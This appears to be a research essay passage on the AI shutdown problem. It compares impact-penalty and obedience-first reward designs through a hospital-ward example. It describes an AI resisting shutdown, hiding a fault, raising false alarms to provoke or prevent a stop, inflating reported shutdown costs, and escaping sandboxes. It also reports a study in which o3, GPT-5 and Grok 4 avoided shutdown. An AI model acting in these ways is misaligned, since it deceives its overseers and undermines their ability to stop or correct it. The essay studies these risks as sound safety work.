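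The EU's AI Act requires that people can halt a high-risk system "in a safe state", but such rules rarely define that state. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may restart.

Perez also describes how, in June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it abruptly withdrew both models from everyone, three days after releasing one of them to the public. Few people can have reorganized their work around the public model in three days, so the harm from stopping it was probably small, but it might not have been if the model had been available for two years.

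Anthropic could carry out that withdrawal regardless of the models' incentives. An impact penalty matters when the AI can influence whether or how a stop happens.

### Exempting stops that people order

A designer could penalize the AI for abandoning the ward on its own but not for stopping when the manager tells it to. With the loss-only handback baseline, the AI would still lose 3 points for an unprompted abrupt stop but none for an ordered one.

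This removes the penalty for obeying, but the AI may still gain by influencing whether the manager gives the order. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the manager will order a stop tonight, and the AI can reduce it to 10% by hiding a fault. A night's work is worth 10 points and an ordered stop is worth zero. The AI's expected score is 7 points if it doesn't hide the fault and 9 if it does.

The AI could also gain by provoking an order to switch it off. Suppose a night's work now loses it 2 points because of penalties for other changes, and the hospital won't approve a handback. Stopping unprompted would lose it 3 points, so it does best if the manager switches it off. It might persuade her to do so by raising a series of false alarms.

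Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. Under Thornley's assumptions, the agent will reliably prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

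The designer could try to make the two outcomes equally good by giving the AI 10 points for obeying. But the reward has to match exactly. At 9 points, the AI still gains by preventing the order, and at 11 it gains by provoking one. The right reward also changes whenever the value of a night's work does.

The designer could instead reject Thornley's assumption that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the button. A penalty for changing the chance of an order would make the AI care about interfering. Hiding the fault changes that chance by 0.2 and gains the AI 2 points, so the penalty has to exceed 10 points per unit of probability. In February 2026, Nayebi published a revised version of his framework that adds a term of this kind to the low-impact objective.

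Such a penalty can also discourage honesty. If the AI warns the manager that staff would miss 6 emergencies tonight without it, she may decide to wait, and the AI would be penalized for making a shutdown order less likely. An AI that discovers its own fault should also tell the manager, even if that leads her to switch it off. Thorstad leaves out Thornley's requirement that an agent never try to cause its own shutdown, because encouraging a shutdown might prevent a catastrophe.

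The test in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* counts an AI as avoiding shutdown if it argues against being shut down by citing, for example, transition risks, sunk costs or users' dependence. A well-behaved AI judges the decision on its merits and offers to help with the transition. But on a hospital ward that depends on the AI, the risk to patients is part of the merits, so a warning about that risk could be either useful advice or resistance to shutdown.

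Exempting ordered stops has another drawback. The AI no longer loses points for how badly an ordered stop goes, so it has no reason to use its last five minutes to tell the nurses which patients to watch. The designer could fix this by comparing how the AI stops with the most orderly way of stopping that the manager's deadline allows. If she says "now", that may mean giving the nurses a list of patients and then stopping. If she says "by the end of the month", it means handing all of the AI's work back to the staff.

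### Charging only for creating dependence

A penalty for creating dependence avoids this problem because the AI has already incurred it by the time anyone proposes a stop. Once dependence has stopped growing, the AI incurs no further penalty whether it stops or continues. While dependence is still growing, the penalty favours stopping, since another month of service would create more dependence.

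But the designer still needs a separate penalty for abrupt stops, and that penalty brings back the incentive to delay.

Refunds for reducing dependence can also bring back the AI's incentive to avoid being switched off. At a weight of 7, a refund of 3 units for training the nurses is worth 21 points, which the AI would lose the chance to earn if the manager switched it off before the training. The designer could avoid this by giving the same refund for training that people carry out after the shutdown.

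The charge helps most when it works early enough to keep the nurses in practice. Staff then miss 2 emergencies whether the AI stops abruptly or hands the work back. The loss-only handback baseline therefore gives zero penalty for both stopping and continuing, so it does not favour delay. The manager can also switch the AI off without unacceptable harm, which is the purpose of Carey and Everitt's caution condition.

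### Ranking obedience above low impact

Designers could accept that stopping has a cost but make obedience matter more. Nayebi's framework from 2025 does this with five objectives, in order of priority:

- Deference: the AI scores +1 if it waits for a person's approval and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.
- Switch access: it loses points for changing the chance that the off switch will work.
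- Truthfulness: it scores +1 if everything it says is true and −1 otherwise.
- Low impact: it loses up to 1 point for changing how well a range of other goals could turn out.
- The task: it earns or loses at most B points.

The AI maximizes a weighted sum of these scores, with weights α₁ to α₅. The weights fall from each objective to the next and must also satisfy three conditions:

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

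α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B / |c|) α₅

Here c is the low-impact score of the smallest harmful change the design must prevent. If B is 10 and c is −0.1, for example, weights of 450, 350, 300, 250 and 1 meet all the conditions. An AI that acts without approval goes from +1 to −1 on deference and loses 900 points. The most it could gain on truthfulness, low impact and the task together is 600 + 250 + 20 = 870. It therefore scores higher by waiting for approval, whatever is at stake on the ward.

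This ordering addresses both dangers. If the low-impact objective includes the cost of stopping, that cost can't outweigh an order to stop. The AI also can't abandon the ward on its own initiative, because switching itself off scores −1 on the most important objective. Thorstad warns that technical solutions to the shutdown problem can greatly reduce performance, and waiting for approval could do so here. If an alert counts as a message, the AI could call a nurse without waiting, but it would need approval before adjusting a patient's oxygen.

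#### What the theorems assume

Nayebi's theorem for a single decision assumes that the AI maximizes exactly this sum. Another theorem allows for errors in what the AI has learned and how it plans, and shows that the probability of a violation grows at most in proportion to those errors.

The theorem for many steps has a much stricter condition. Let γ be how much the AI values a reward at the next step compared with the same reward now, and let M be the sum of the weights, with the task weight multiplied by B. A safety margin is the amount the AI loses by breaking a rule minus the most it could gain, and each margin must exceed 2Mγ / (1 − γ).

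The margin for low impact can't be larger than α₄, and the conditions on the weights make M more than 4.5 times α₄, so γ must be below 0.1. Turner and colleagues used a γ of 0.996 in their tests. An AI with γ below 0.1 values tomorrow's reward at less than a tenth of tonight's, but the ward comes to depend on the AI over months. An AI with a higher γ might still obey, but this theorem does not cover it.

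Obedience also doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since Nayebi proves that a perfectly correctable AI can still leave people worse off. His result on net benefit requires a vigilant manager and the caution condition, and the ward that depends on the AI doesn't meet the caution condition.

#### Which baseline the low-impact objective uses

In the 2025 version, the AI compares what it predicts will follow an action with what it currently believes about the world. This is close to the present-state baseline that Turner warned about. If the other goals include patients' safety, a stop that raises missed emergencies from 1 to 6 counts as impact. This doesn't lead the AI to resist the stop, because deference has priority.

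Nayebi's revised version uses stepwise inaction instead, so the low-impact objective no longer counts the harm an abrupt stop does to patients. The AI would still obey and avoid switching itself off, but it would have no reason to prefer a way to stop that is safer for patients.

Putting truthfulness above low impact doesn't protect honest warnings either. An AI that stays silent gets the full score for truthfulness, because it has said nothing false. If a warning would change the chance of a shutdown, the AI scores better on the revised low-impact objective by staying silent. This is another reason for the hospital to require scheduled reports on the cost of stopping.

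### Making shutdown the AI's main goal

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) examines the opposite approach, giving the AI the primary goal of being shut down. The designers put the AI inside two sandboxes, barriers that limit what it can reach. The inner one is weak enough that any worrying ability would let the AI break out and reach an off switch just beyond it. The outer one is as strong as possible. An AI that can't reach the switch turns to its secondary goal of being useful.

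For example, the designers might worry about an AI gaining unrestricted access to the web. They could set up a public website that opens the inner sandbox when the AI visits it, and tell the AI about the site. If the AI gained web access, it would use it to visit the site and switch itself off before doing anything else.

Conitzer acknowledges that such an AI could do great harm before it shuts down. It might destroy the world to make sure it stops, or create other powerful AIs to check that it stays off. It might also delay shutting down while it rearranges the world to make its plan more reliable. The goal therefore has to be a quick, graceful shutdown that has little effect on anything else. Conitzer suggests that research on low impact could help specify this goal.

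The baseline would also matter here. Under stepwise inaction, leaving the ward abruptly counts as having no impact, so a low-impact requirement would let the AI leave at any moment. A handback baseline would penalize that exit, but a handback takes 28 nights. Conitzer wants a quick shutdown because people may not like what the AI does in the meantime, so "quick" and "graceful" conflict on a ward that depends on the AI.

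Conitzer also considers an AI that fails to reach the switch for years, then succeeds after people have come to depend on it completely. This is more likely if the way out takes a long time, so Conitzer recommends puzzles that the AI will either solve immediately or never solve. People might be able to return to an earlier, less capable AI if the damage isn't too immediate. But if a widely publicized discovery helped the AI escape, the earlier AI might use it too.

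### An experiment to separate the replies

Researchers could compare these designs in a version of Correction set on a ward with a simulated nurse. The nurse's skill would fade on nights when the AI did her rounds and recover when she practised. At random times, a simulated manager would order the AI to stop, either immediately or with 28 nights' notice. In some runs, the AI would have a fault that it couldn't detect.

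In a simulation, the harm from stopping the AI is easy to measure. The researchers can copy the ward at any moment, switch the AI off in the copy, and compare the result with a run in which the ward never had an AI. They can also vary how fast the nurse's skill fades while keeping the task reward the same, to separate the effect of the penalty from that of the AI's ordinary reason to keep working.

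The researchers could deduct points from the AI for disabling the switch and find the largest deduction it will accept to delay an ordered stop by one night. Counting how often it disables the switch would not be enough, because an AI that gains even slightly from doing so may do it every time. The table gives the largest deductions predicted from the ward's figures, with 10 points for a night's work and a penalty weight of 1. It assumes that the nurse's skill is steady when the order comes.

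| Design | Nurse in practice (2 missed after an abrupt stop) | Dependent ward (6 missed) | More dependent ward (12 missed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, symmetric | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Handback, loss-only | 10 | 13 | 17 |
| Handback, loss-only, ordered stops exempt | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Charge for creating dependence only | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Obedience ranked first | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the objection is right, the number in the second row should rise with the stopping cost. The exemption and the penalty for creating dependence should both keep it constant, so distinguishing them takes another test. The researchers could make the AI lose 2 points for each night it works on the dependent ward, and rule out a handback. The AI with the exemption should then try to provoke an order to stop, because it loses 3 points if it leaves on its own. The AI with only the penalty should leave immediately. The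 AI that ranks obedience first should keep working until someone stops it, and the researchers could raise γ to see whether it still does so when it plans months ahead.

A second stage could use language models, some of which have resisted shutdown without any impact penalty. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

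A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. The orders on the simulated ward should therefore be equally clear in every run, so that confusion isn't mistaken for resistance. Thorstad also points out that the original task involved no significant harm.

The researchers could then compare the harm the AI tells the manager a shutdown would cause with the harm they measure. If they measure 6 missed emergencies, and the AI reports 6 both in its monthly report and when the manager proposes a shutdown, it is giving her useful information. If it reports 6 in the monthly report but 10 when she proposes a shutdown, it is trying to stay on.
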